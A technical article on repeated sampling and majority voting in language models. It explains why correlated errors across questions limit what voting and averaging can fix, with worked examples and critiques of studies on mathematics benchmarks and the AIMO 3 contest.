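# Repeated sampling from one language model: correlated errors and false confidence

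## What repeated samples share, and what voting can and cannot remove

Repeated sampling means asking one language model the same question several times and combining the answers, usually by keeping the most common one or taking an average. The replies usually differ, and any one of them may be wrong by chance. Combining many replies reduces these chance errors but not the errors they share, so a large majority can agree on a wrong answer.

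The relevant statistics come from an eighteenth-century theorem about juries and from the ordinary theory of survey samples, and they apply to people as well as to machines. They are hard to apply correctly here because a model's samples are independent of each other in one sense and heavily correlated in another.

### How one prompt produces many answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text. An early pick can change the final answer. If one run of a geometry problem begins by setting up coordinates and another begins by looking for similar triangles, the two may well reach different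 answers.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each pick is. The software divides all the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose one token has a probability of 70% at T = 1 and its only rival has 30%. At T = 0.5 the split is about 84 to 16, and at T = 2 it is about 60 to 40. Near T = 0 the likelier token wins practically every time, and the runs become almost identical. Changing the temperature never makes the rival the likelier token, and it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Some models do not let users set the temperature. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the 16 models that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran on programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, did not accept a temperature setting.

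Majority voting discards the reasoning in a batch of repeated samples and returns the most common final answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes (strictly, a plurality vote). Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models under the name "self-consistency". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual temperature and reports results for PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The model scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning per problem and 74.4% with a vote of 40, without retraining or outside help. Any account of voting has to explain both this gain and the roughly one quarter of problems that the vote still got wrong.

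### Condorcet's theorem and its independence premise

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classical argument for voting in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, and the voters' successes are independent, meaning that learning one voter is right does not change the chance that another is. Then, for odd numbers of voters, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time with 25 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If p is below 1/2, the probability instead falls toward 0 as the group grows, so the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

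Votes can be statistically dependent even when no vote influences another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns, so secret ballots and silent jurors don't guarantee independence. If twelve jurors who never speak to each other all watch the same convincing liar testify, they will tend to go wrong together, because their votes have a common cause. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Condorcet's assumptions imply that the votes are linked only through the truth about whether the defendant is guilty. In a real trial, they are also linked through the evidence that every juror saw, which can be misleading.

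Samples from one language model don't influence each other, because no run sees any other run. But they share the network, the prompt and the temperature, and differ only in the random picks. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion and shows that the right one depends on what the opinion-holders perceive in common. Two of these notions are enough for model samples. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, but not across a collection of questions.

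### One question: the vote finds the commonest answer

For a fixed model, prompt, temperature and question, each possible final answer has a definite probability, perhaps 64% for "12", 30% for "18" and 6% for a scatter of other numbers. Every sample is a draw from that distribution, and separate draws are independent in the same way as successive rolls of one loaded die. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) takes this as its formal starting assumption. The assumption can fail for practical reasons, such as a provider reusing stored replies or changing its servers in the middle of an experiment, but it correctly describes the sampling procedure.

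By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model produces it, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) derives what this means for a correct answer and a wrong one. As samples accumulate, the probability that the correct answer gets more votes tends to 1 if the model produces it more often, to 0 if the model produces the wrong one more often, and to 1/2 if the model produces both equally often.

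The convergence is fast when the leading answer has a clear lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that K samples return the model's commonest answer. With m possible answers and a gap γ between the probabilities of the commonest and the runner-up, that probability is at least

1 − (m − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2).

For two answers that split 80 to 20, the gap is 0.6, and a vote over 25 samples returns the more common answer at least 98.9% of the time. For a 55 to 45 split, the bound is useless at 25 samples but reaches 99.3% at 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if a model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, a vote over 25 samples will return that wrong answer at least 98.9% of the time.

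*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) calls the vote a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither is a strong model by late-2026 standards, and a better one would fail this way on fewer problems. But on the problems where a model does fail this way, taking more samples makes the vote more certain to be wrong.

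Ota and colleagues built a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. It guarantees a limit on the chance of misidentifying the model's most common answer, but they state that this does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Their motivating example is emergency-room triage, where a model's score might decide how soon a doctor sees a patient. To guarantee correctness as well, a hospital would need patients whose correct scores it already knew.

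When wrong answers differ from each other, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes, which is impossible in the two-option jury. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are scattered over many values, the vote still picks the correct one. This is a large part of why voting works on problems with numerical answers, where different mistakes tend to give different answers. The same passage also states that, with p above 0.5, majority voting approaches 100% accuracy as the number of samples grows. That is true of any single question the model gets right more than half the time, but not necessarily of a test on which its average accuracy is above half. Most of the false confidence comes from applying the single-question result to the whole test.

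### Many questions: the errors are correlated

Write p_q for the probability that one sample is correct on question q, and p̄ for the average of p_q over all the questions of interest. Let X₁ and X₂ record whether two samples on the same randomly chosen question are correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Given the question the two samples are independent, so the chance that both are correct is p_q². Averaged over questions, that chance is the mean of p_q². If the samples were independent across questions too, it would be p̄². The difference between the mean of the squares and the square of the mean is by definition the variance of p_q, so the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is Var(p_q). Each of them on its own has variance p̄(1 − p̄). Dividing gives the error correlation:

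ρ = Var(p_q) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

If every question were equally hard for the model, Var(p_q) would be 0 and so would ρ. If the model were either always right or always wrong on each question, ρ would be 1 and a second sample would add nothing. The samples are correlated because they all answer the same question, even though none of them influences another. A wrong answer in one sample is evidence that the question is hard for this model.

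What this does to a vote shows up in the variance of the vote share, the fraction of n samples that are correct. For independent votes that variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/n, which shrinks to nothing. With a correlation of ρ between every pair it is

p̄(1 − p̄)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which shrinks only as far as ρ p̄(1 − p̄). *Odds Law* (2026) gives the derivation in general form and turns it into an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose share would vary as much:

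n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches a limit of 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.1, the vote share from a thousand correlated samples varies about as much as the share from ten independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same variance formula and compares the result to an echo chamber. The comparison fits the outcome better than the cause, because the samples are generated without influencing one another as people in an echo chamber do.

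### A worked example: 70 questions and 30 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with two possible answers. A model is right 90% of the time on 70 of them and 20% of the time on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

If the samples were independent jurors, each right 69% of the time, then by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote of 25 would be right about 98% of the time. The actual figure is about 70%. The vote is almost never wrong on the 70 easier questions, but it is right only about once in 2,700 votes on the 30 harder ones. Voting therefore raises accuracy on the easier questions and lowers it on the harder ones, and the two changes nearly cancel.

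The variance of p_q is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.103, and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, so ρ is about 0.48. Two samples are both wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% if they were independent. The ceiling 1/ρ is about 2.1.

| Votes | Accuracy if votes were independent | Actual accuracy | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 71.2% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 82% | 71.1% | 1.7 |
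| 25 | 98% | 70.0% | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 70% | 2.1 |

The best result in the table comes from three votes. With more votes, the results get slightly worse, because accuracy on the easier questions can barely improve, while on the harder ones the correct answer wins by chance less often.

The level of agreement between samples does little to show whether the vote is wrong. About 90% of the samples agree on questions the vote gets right, and about 80% agree on those it gets wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer and the wrong samples all match. Suppose 21 of 25 samples give one answer and 4 give the other. A reader who treats the samples as independent and each 69% reliable, and who starts with no preference between the answers, would put the odds on the majority answer at about 800,000 to 1. Given the test's actual mix of questions, the majority answer is right about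 63% of the time.

For simplicity, the example uses only two kinds of question and assumes that all wrong samples on a question give the same answer. If the 80% of samples that are wrong on a hard question were instead spread evenly over sixteen different answers, each wrong answer would get 5%, the correct answer would lead with 20%, and a large enough vote would get the question right. Whether voting succeeds therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p_q.

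### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The *Jury Theorems* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what it calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and the example shows it. Condorcet's theorem requires both. The samples are independent on any single question, but the model is not competent on every question. Across all the questions, the model is competent on average, at 69%, but the samples are no longer independent. According to the entry, a group in the limit does as well as the facts it works from. For a two-answer test, this means that as the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions with p_q above 1/2, plus half the share at exactly 1/2, which is 70% here.

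So the accuracy of a very large vote depends on how many questions the model gets right less than half the time, while ρ measures how much the model's accuracy varies across questions. If the model in the example were instead right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the rest, ρ would be 0.21 and the effective number of votes could never exceed 4.7. Voting would still work, because the model would be right more than half the time on every question. A vote of 25 samples would be right about 85% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 more than 99.9%. *Odds Law* proves the general result that correlation from any source makes accuracy improve more slowly as votes are added, but leaves an error that more votes cannot remove only when some shared circumstance pushes the voters' chance of being right below one half.

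People still often estimate accuracy from the effective number of votes by assuming that the vote share follows a bell curve with the matching variance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this, and its formula gives 72% for the 70/30 test, close to the true 70%. For the 95/55 test in the limit of many votes, it gives 89%, but the true accuracy is 100%. The approximation is useful when only ρ and the average accuracy are known, but its error can be much larger in some cases than in others.

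### How large the correlation is in practice

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode. They ran each problem five times with each of two prompts and had the site's own judge mark the programs. They then used the formula above to compute ρ for each model. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, which puts the ceiling for the median model at 1.34 votes. ρ was high because p_q was mostly near 1 or near 0. Averaged over the models, about 80% of the problems either passed on all five runs or failed on all five.

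That measurement used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than people generally use for voting. A higher temperature makes individual runs less predictable, and Zhou and colleagues leave open how it would change their numbers. They also note that a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would give a different result. The value of ρ depends on the model, the questions and the setting.

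Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, worked at a temperature of 0.7 and on a different kind of task. Seven open models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question was correct, ten times per item. To avoid counting the plain difference between correct and incorrect answers as correlation, they analysed the two groups separately. On the balanced half of their benchmark ρ still came out between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would barely have helped. For the most correlated model under the standard prompt, going from ten to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. (These are repeated ratings by a single judge; correlations between different judges are a separate matter.)

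Zhang and Martinez present their result as the failure of an independence assumption, and the assumption does fail across items. This is consistent with their proposed model, which correctly treats the ratings of any one item as independent, given that item's own probability of acceptance.

The votes on a single question cannot be used to estimate ρ, which depends on how p_q varies from question to question. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a study of voting on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, begins with the effective-votes formula and notes that at ρ = 0.3 eight attempts are worth 2.6. Nitarach then estimates ρ from the votes on each problem separately. If v of N votes are correct and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is (s − p̂²)/(p̂(1 − p̂)), where s is the share of pairs of votes in which both are correct. All nineteen estimates are negative, and Nitarach concludes that samples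 at high temperature already have no correlation left to remove. But s equals v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), so the estimate is always −1/(N − 1), regardless of v. The paper's values match this, at −0.143 for 8 votes, −0.067 for 16 and −0.5 for 3. The paper also finds that giving the samples different prompts did not raise the score, and this finding is unaffected because it rests on the competition results.

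### Numerical answers: bias and variance

Averaging has the same limit as voting, and the algebra is shorter. Let t be the true value of some quantity. Write the answer in sample i as t + b + eᵢ, where b is the bias, the part of the error that recurs in every sample, and eᵢ is the random part, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of n samples is t + b + ē, where ē is the average of the random parts and has variance σ²/n. Squaring the error gives b² + 2bē + ē². The middle term averages to zero, so

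expected squared error = b² + σ²/n.

Repetition reduces only the second term. Its square root, σ/√n, is the standard error, which researchers usually report as the uncertainty of an average. The standard error does not include b, and studying the samples cannot reveal b, because a set of samples centred on the wrong value looks exactly like a set centred on the right one.

Suppose a bridge is 500 metres long, and a model's estimates of its length centre on 510 metres with a standard deviation of 20. A 95% interval, the average estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, should contain the true length 95 times in 100.

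| Samples | Standard error | Typical error (root mean square) | Chance that the 95% interval contains 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 22.4 m | 92% |
| 4 | 10 m | 14.1 m | 83% |
| 25 | 4 m | 10.8 m | 29% |
| 100 | 2 m | 10.2 m | 0.1% |

Averaging a hundred samples cuts the typical error by more than half, so the average is a better single estimate than one draw. But the stated uncertainty falls tenfold. With four samples, the interval is only slightly too narrow, because the random scatter is large enough that the interval usually contains the true value despite the bias. By a hundred samples, the interval has become so narrow that it nearly always misses the true value.

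If the bias varies from question to question and averages zero, two samples' errors have a correlation of Var(b) / (Var(b) + σ²), which can be used in the earlier formulas. Biases of plus or minus 10 metres with this scatter give a correlation of 0.2, so a hundred guesses are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no number of guesses is worth more than 5. If the bias is in the same direction on every question, averaging over more questions does not remove it either.

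### Where the shared error comes from

We know from measured correlations and from how sampling works that repeated samples share errors. The network's weights, the prompt and the temperature together fix the distribution of answers, and every sample comes from that distribution. The evidence about which of these three produces a given mistake is more uneven.

The evidence that a shared ingredient can bias every sample is strongest for the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of the use of language models in psychology, collects experiments in which trivial format changes, such as extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had reported. A thousand samples with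 the original labels would not have revealed this, because they all had the same labels. The prompt is also the easiest shared ingredient to vary, and spreading the samples over several wordings turns some of the bias into scatter that averaging can reduce.

Training data is a likely source of factual errors. If a model has never seen the date of a treaty, or has mostly seen a wrong one, every sample is affected. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish gaps in knowledge, which recur in all samples, from slips in reasoning, which differ between samples, to explain why voting helps with reasoning but does little for recall. The account is plausible, but it synthesizes other people's findings and adds no new measurement. They also infer from the large gain on GSM8K that reasoning errors are close to independent, which goes too far. By their own account,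 wrong lines of reasoning lead to different answers. If the errors were also nearly independent across questions, 40 votes should have left almost no questions wrong, but a quarter were still wrong.

The effect of tuning is the least certain. After the initial training, developers tune a model towards helpful and agreeable replies, and Lin lists less varied answers among the likely side effects. Lin is discussing a personality questionnaire, where such a model endorses every flattering item and the items then correlate with each other. It is a reasonable guess that tuning also makes repeated answers to a single question less varied. Zhang and Martinez's results cannot settle this, because all seven judges they tested had been tuned in this way. Among those judges, the correlation had no apparent relation to size, model family or whether the model reasoned at length before answering.

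None of this lets a user tell beforehand which questions carry a shared error. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that they have no criterion for it and can only observe afterwards where voting helped and where it didn't. Zhang and Martinez tried having each model rate the difficulty of every item from 1 to 5. The ratings rose with actual error, but only weakly. In the six models that allowed a comparison, the ratings accounted for at most 35% of the extra variance that correlated errors cause, and for under 15% in four of them.

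## Majority voting on competition mathematics

Repeated sampling has worked best on mathematics problems with numerical answers. A program can compare two numbers exactly, so counting votes is easy, and mistakes can be spread across many different wrong numbers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) argued for majority voting largely with problems of this kind.

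### The original experiments

Each prompt began with eight worked examples that showed their reasoning. The model then answered the new problem 40 times with some randomness, and a program extracted the number after "The answer is" from each reply and kept the most common one. For comparison, Wang and colleagues generated one reply using the model's most likely token at every step.

In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. In the single reply, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled reply, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both sampled replies gave the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend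 to end at the same answer even when they differ, and that incorrect ones agree less often.

Majority voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 60.1% to 78.0%, about the same 18-point gain as PaLM-540B's. On MultiArith, an easier set, PaLM-540B went from 94.7% to 99.3%, so the vote removed most of its few errors. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, gained only about three points on GSM8K, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the improvement.

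A control experiment showed that the gain from voting depended on more than the number of votes. On GSM8K, LaMDA-137B, another Google model, scored 17.1% with one reply and 27.7% with a vote over 40 random samples under a single ordering of the worked examples. When the model instead answered each problem without randomness under 40 different orderings, the vote scored 19.2%. Shuffling the examples evidently changed the reasoning much less than random sampling did.

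### How an answer with 35% of the votes can win

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to each of two problems 35% of the time. On the first problem, the other 65% of its answers are split evenly among thirteen wrong numbers, at 5% each. On the second, one wrong number gets 45%, and the remaining 20% is split evenly among four others. A single sample is equally reliable on both problems, but a vote over many independent samples will almost always be right on the first and wrong on the second.

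| Samples | Chance the vote is correct, wrong answers scattered | Chance the vote is correct, one wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 25 | 97% | 29% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 1% |

A counting problem where it is natural to count every arrangement twice could easily produce the second pattern. Slips in long arithmetic are more likely to produce the first, since they can happen at many different steps.

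The scattered pattern is common, at least for weak models. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right on 45% of the problems. But more than half of the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes. Under Condorcet's theorem for two options, the limit would have been 20%.

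### Easy and hard questions in one test

Wrong answers are more likely to agree when the model chooses from a few fixed options. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims by choosing one of four verdicts. On one claim, the model picked the correct verdict 67% of the time, so with enough votes the majority was nearly certain to be right. On another, it picked the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so with enough votes the majority was nearly certain to be wrong. Accuracy over the whole set rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000.

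Chen and colleagues call a question hard if the likeliest wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, and easy if it is less probable. For a test with two options per question, they derive the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the model's accuracy on them, and p₂ its accuracy on the hard ones. When accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks, up to rounding, at

K* = 2 · ln[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

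For the earlier test of 70 easier and 30 harder questions, with accuracies of 90% and 20%, the formula gives an optimum of 3.9 votes. A vote between two options needs an odd number, and accuracy on this test peaks at three votes, which are very slightly more accurate than five. The formula is correct, but the accompanying theorem reverses the conditions on α, so it wrongly implies that accuracy on this test keeps rising with every added vote.

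In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. Let p be the share of samples with the correct answer. If another answer is more common, voting over very many samples lowers accuracy by p, which can't be more than a half. If the correct answer is the most common, voting raises accuracy by 1 − p. With four options, the most common answer may have little more than a quarter of the samples, so the gain can approach 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 and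 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Both models are small and neither was trained to reason at length, so the proportions will differ for stronger models.

### What stronger models leave for a vote to fix

Voting can only change an answer when the samples disagree, and samples from strong models disagree less often. The clearest figures come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which compares the first of five samples with the majority of all five on 1,037 law school admission test questions. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they were usually wrong all five times. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Small models still gained 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points, but voting changed more of their answers in both directions. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it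 corrected 98 answers and made 58 correct answers wrong.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo considers this gain too small for fifteen times as much sampling. But the error rate fell by four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, which could be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences. The evidence is thin, because the change amounts to a handful of problems and a second model picked the most consistent answer rather than counting votes.

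Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made the same adjustment across eight open models. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for models that reason at length before answering and 3.5 points for models that don't. Both gains were a quarter of the errors available to fix. The shares were equal even though a reasoning model's wrong answers coincide more often, because it also goes wrong on fewer problems.

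Large raw gains still occur when a model is weak and its answers vary. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to explore more ways of solving each problem. It reports that a vote over the trained model's samples beat its average single sample by 7.2 points across five mathematics benchmarks.

### Coverage and the problem of choosing

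Coverage is the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample has probability p of being correct on a given question, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, that probability is about 10% with 100 samples and 99.995% with 10,000. A majority vote would still almost never return the correct answer, because an answer with 0.1% of the samples is very unlikely to be the most common one.

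In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, which is all but two of the problems. They tried selecting the correct answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a separate network trained to grade answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. The method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Bay and Yearick more recently found a similar pattern for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, with coverage at 88% and majority-vote accuracy levelling off at 45% by about 64 samples.

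Extra samples help when there is a checker. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real software faults to repair and used each project's own test suite to judge the attempts. The model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The test suites were not fully reliable, since on 11.3% of these faults they could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on another.

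High coverage can also overstate a model's ability. Repeated random guesses on a four-option question will eventually include the right option, and a sample can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct replies to GSM8K problems by hand and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so luck was not the main explanation there, though it could be on multiple-choice tests.

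### Eight votes per problem at AIMO 3

Nitarach's study comes from AIMO 3, the third contest for the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. Each entrant submits a program that has five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so wrong answers can take many different values.

Nitarach had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each problem eight times at a temperature of 1.0. The model could run Python code during its attempts. The program stopped early once four attempts agreed, and it gave somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model's token choices were less uncertain. Nitarach reports that 21 runs of this unmodified system had a mean score of 39.3, a standard deviation of 1.7 and a range from 34 to 42.

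Nitarach tried to make the eight attempts less alike by varying their prompts. Some attempts received the original instructions, while others were told to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem first. Three mixtures, each run once, scored 40, 40 and 38, for an average of 39.3, exactly the baseline. Three runs are too few to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. The most evenly mixed set of prompts did score lowest, but unmodified runs routinely differ from each other by as much.

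The submission log also lists only 18 unmodified runs, while the published baseline has 21 scores. The three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38, so the baseline probably includes the mixed-prompt runs it is supposed to be compared with. Without them, the mean is still 39.3 and the standard deviation rises to 1.8. If the three mixtures are treated as one group with the same scatter as the baseline, the results make a true change of more than about two and a half problems unlikely in either direction, but a gain of one problem could easily have gone unnoticed.

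The alternative prompts did look weaker when all eight attempts used the same one. Seven such runs, over five different prompts, averaged 37.7. Mixing them in may therefore have reduced accuracy per attempt and recovered a little through variety, but the scores can't separate the two effects. Changing the model made a much larger difference: the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs.

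Other evidence suggests that the kind of diversity matters. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that, in three settings, an eight-sample vote was 5 to 11 points more accurate when the samples covered four distinct solution approaches instead of one. Its prompts named mathematical ideas suited to each problem, whereas Nitarach's gave the same general advice for every problem. The AIMO 3 results are therefore not enough to conclude that varied prompts don't help.

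### How much the vote lost by choosing badly

The contest's organisers measured gpt-oss-120b's coverage at about 45.5 problems out of 50 with 20 samples (95% interval 43 to 48) and about 49 with 100 samples. Nitarach reports that the best voting run scored six points below the 45.5 and calls this gap selection loss, meaning that the correct answer was among the samples but a more common wrong answer won the vote.

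Coverage is 3.5 points above the best run, which scored 42, and 6.2 points above the average run. The average is the fairer comparison because the best of many runs scores high partly by luck.

But even 6.2 reflects more than bad choices. The coverage figure allows 20 samples and the vote had at most eight, so some correct answers will have first appeared after the eighth sample, and no method of choosing among eight could have returned them. The organisers' figure is also for the contest's private problems, while Nitarach's scores appear to come from the public leaderboard, which uses a different set. Some selection loss is very likely, given how large it is elsewhere, but measuring it would require the correct answers and all eight samples for each problem.

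### An estimate of correlation that ignores the votes

Nitarach blames the failure of the mixed prompts on errors that were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated. The estimate behind this claim always comes out at −1/(N − 1), and a short substitution shows why. With v of N votes correct, p̂ is v/N, the share s of correct pairs is v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), and the estimate is

ρ̂ = (s − p̂²) / (p̂(1 − p̂)).

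Replacing v with Np̂ gives s = p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1). Subtracting p̂² then leaves

s − p̂² = p̂ · [(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1),

and dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves −1/(N − 1). The number of correct votes has cancelled out.

The reason is the same as with a pack of cards, where drawing one red card leaves one fewer for the second draw, whatever the mix of colours. The paper also reports −0.250, −0.167 and −0.100, the values that 5, 7 and 11 votes must give. Nitarach takes the nineteen negative results as a sign that wrong answers are scattered, but the formula does not depend on which wrong answers the model gave.

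The formula also divides zero by zero when all the votes or none of them are correct, so Nitarach leaves those problems out, even though they matter most. Suppose a model votes eight times on each of ten problems, and five problems get eight correct votes, three get none and two get four. Two votes on the same problem are nearly always both right or both wrong, and putting the averages over all ten problems into the same formula gives a correlation of 0.76. Nitarach's procedure would discard eight of the ten problems and give −0.143 for each of the other two.

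Bay and Yearick describe a valid estimator of the correlation between errors, which compares the spread in accuracy between problems with the spread within them. On the samples that Brown and colleagues published, it gives correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics benchmarks. Bay and Yearick also prove that the true correlation can't be negative for samples drawn this way. They still cite Nitarach's conclusion that high temperature largely decorrelates the errors, but Nitarach never measured the correlation across problems.

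If the system had the same 79% chance of solving each of the 50 contest problems, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 2.9. The 18 unmodified runs have a standard deviation of 1.8. Their scores vary less because the system solves some problems nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. Assuming that every run faced the same problems, the correlation between two runs' results on one problem is 1 − 1.8²/2.9², or about 0.6. This rough estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 18 runs, and it describes whole votes, not single samples. It is still hard to reconcile with equal difficulty and uncorrelated errors.

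The same problem affects the paper's figure of 69% accuracy per attempt. Nitarach worked backwards from the average score, assuming independent votes and equally hard problems, rather than counting correct attempts. The contest scored the prompt experiments against known answers, so they still show that these particular prompts produced no large gain for this model.

### Choosing by checking

Nitarach suggests that choosing among the samples in a better way could recover some of the lost points, but does not test this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a test of judging methods with the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on the related task of telling valid written proofs from invalid ones. Each method had to keep at least 95% of the valid proofs. Under that rule, a single judgment could not reject any invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university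 contest. A vote over 16 judgments rejected 38.4% of them, and a verifier designed to look for errors rejected 70.4%.

Proofs have also become the harder test in competition mathematics. Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The leading systems of 2025 had scored 35 points out of 42. Olympiad contestants write full proofs, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence, so there is no final answer to count in a majority vote.

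*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron system, in which three checkpoints (saved versions of a model from its training) write many candidate proofs in parallel. Their prompts call for different strategies, such as proving smaller lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. A panel of checkpoints scores and criticizes every candidate, and the next round uses the criticisms to revise the most promising proofs. The search ends after the first round in which the panel unanimously accepts a proof, or after eight rounds. The system then judges the finalists again, with a much larger budget, before selecting the proof to submit. Because the judges come from the same model family as the writers, they may overlook the same gaps, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be among unrelated judges.

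## Agreement between samples used as a confidence score

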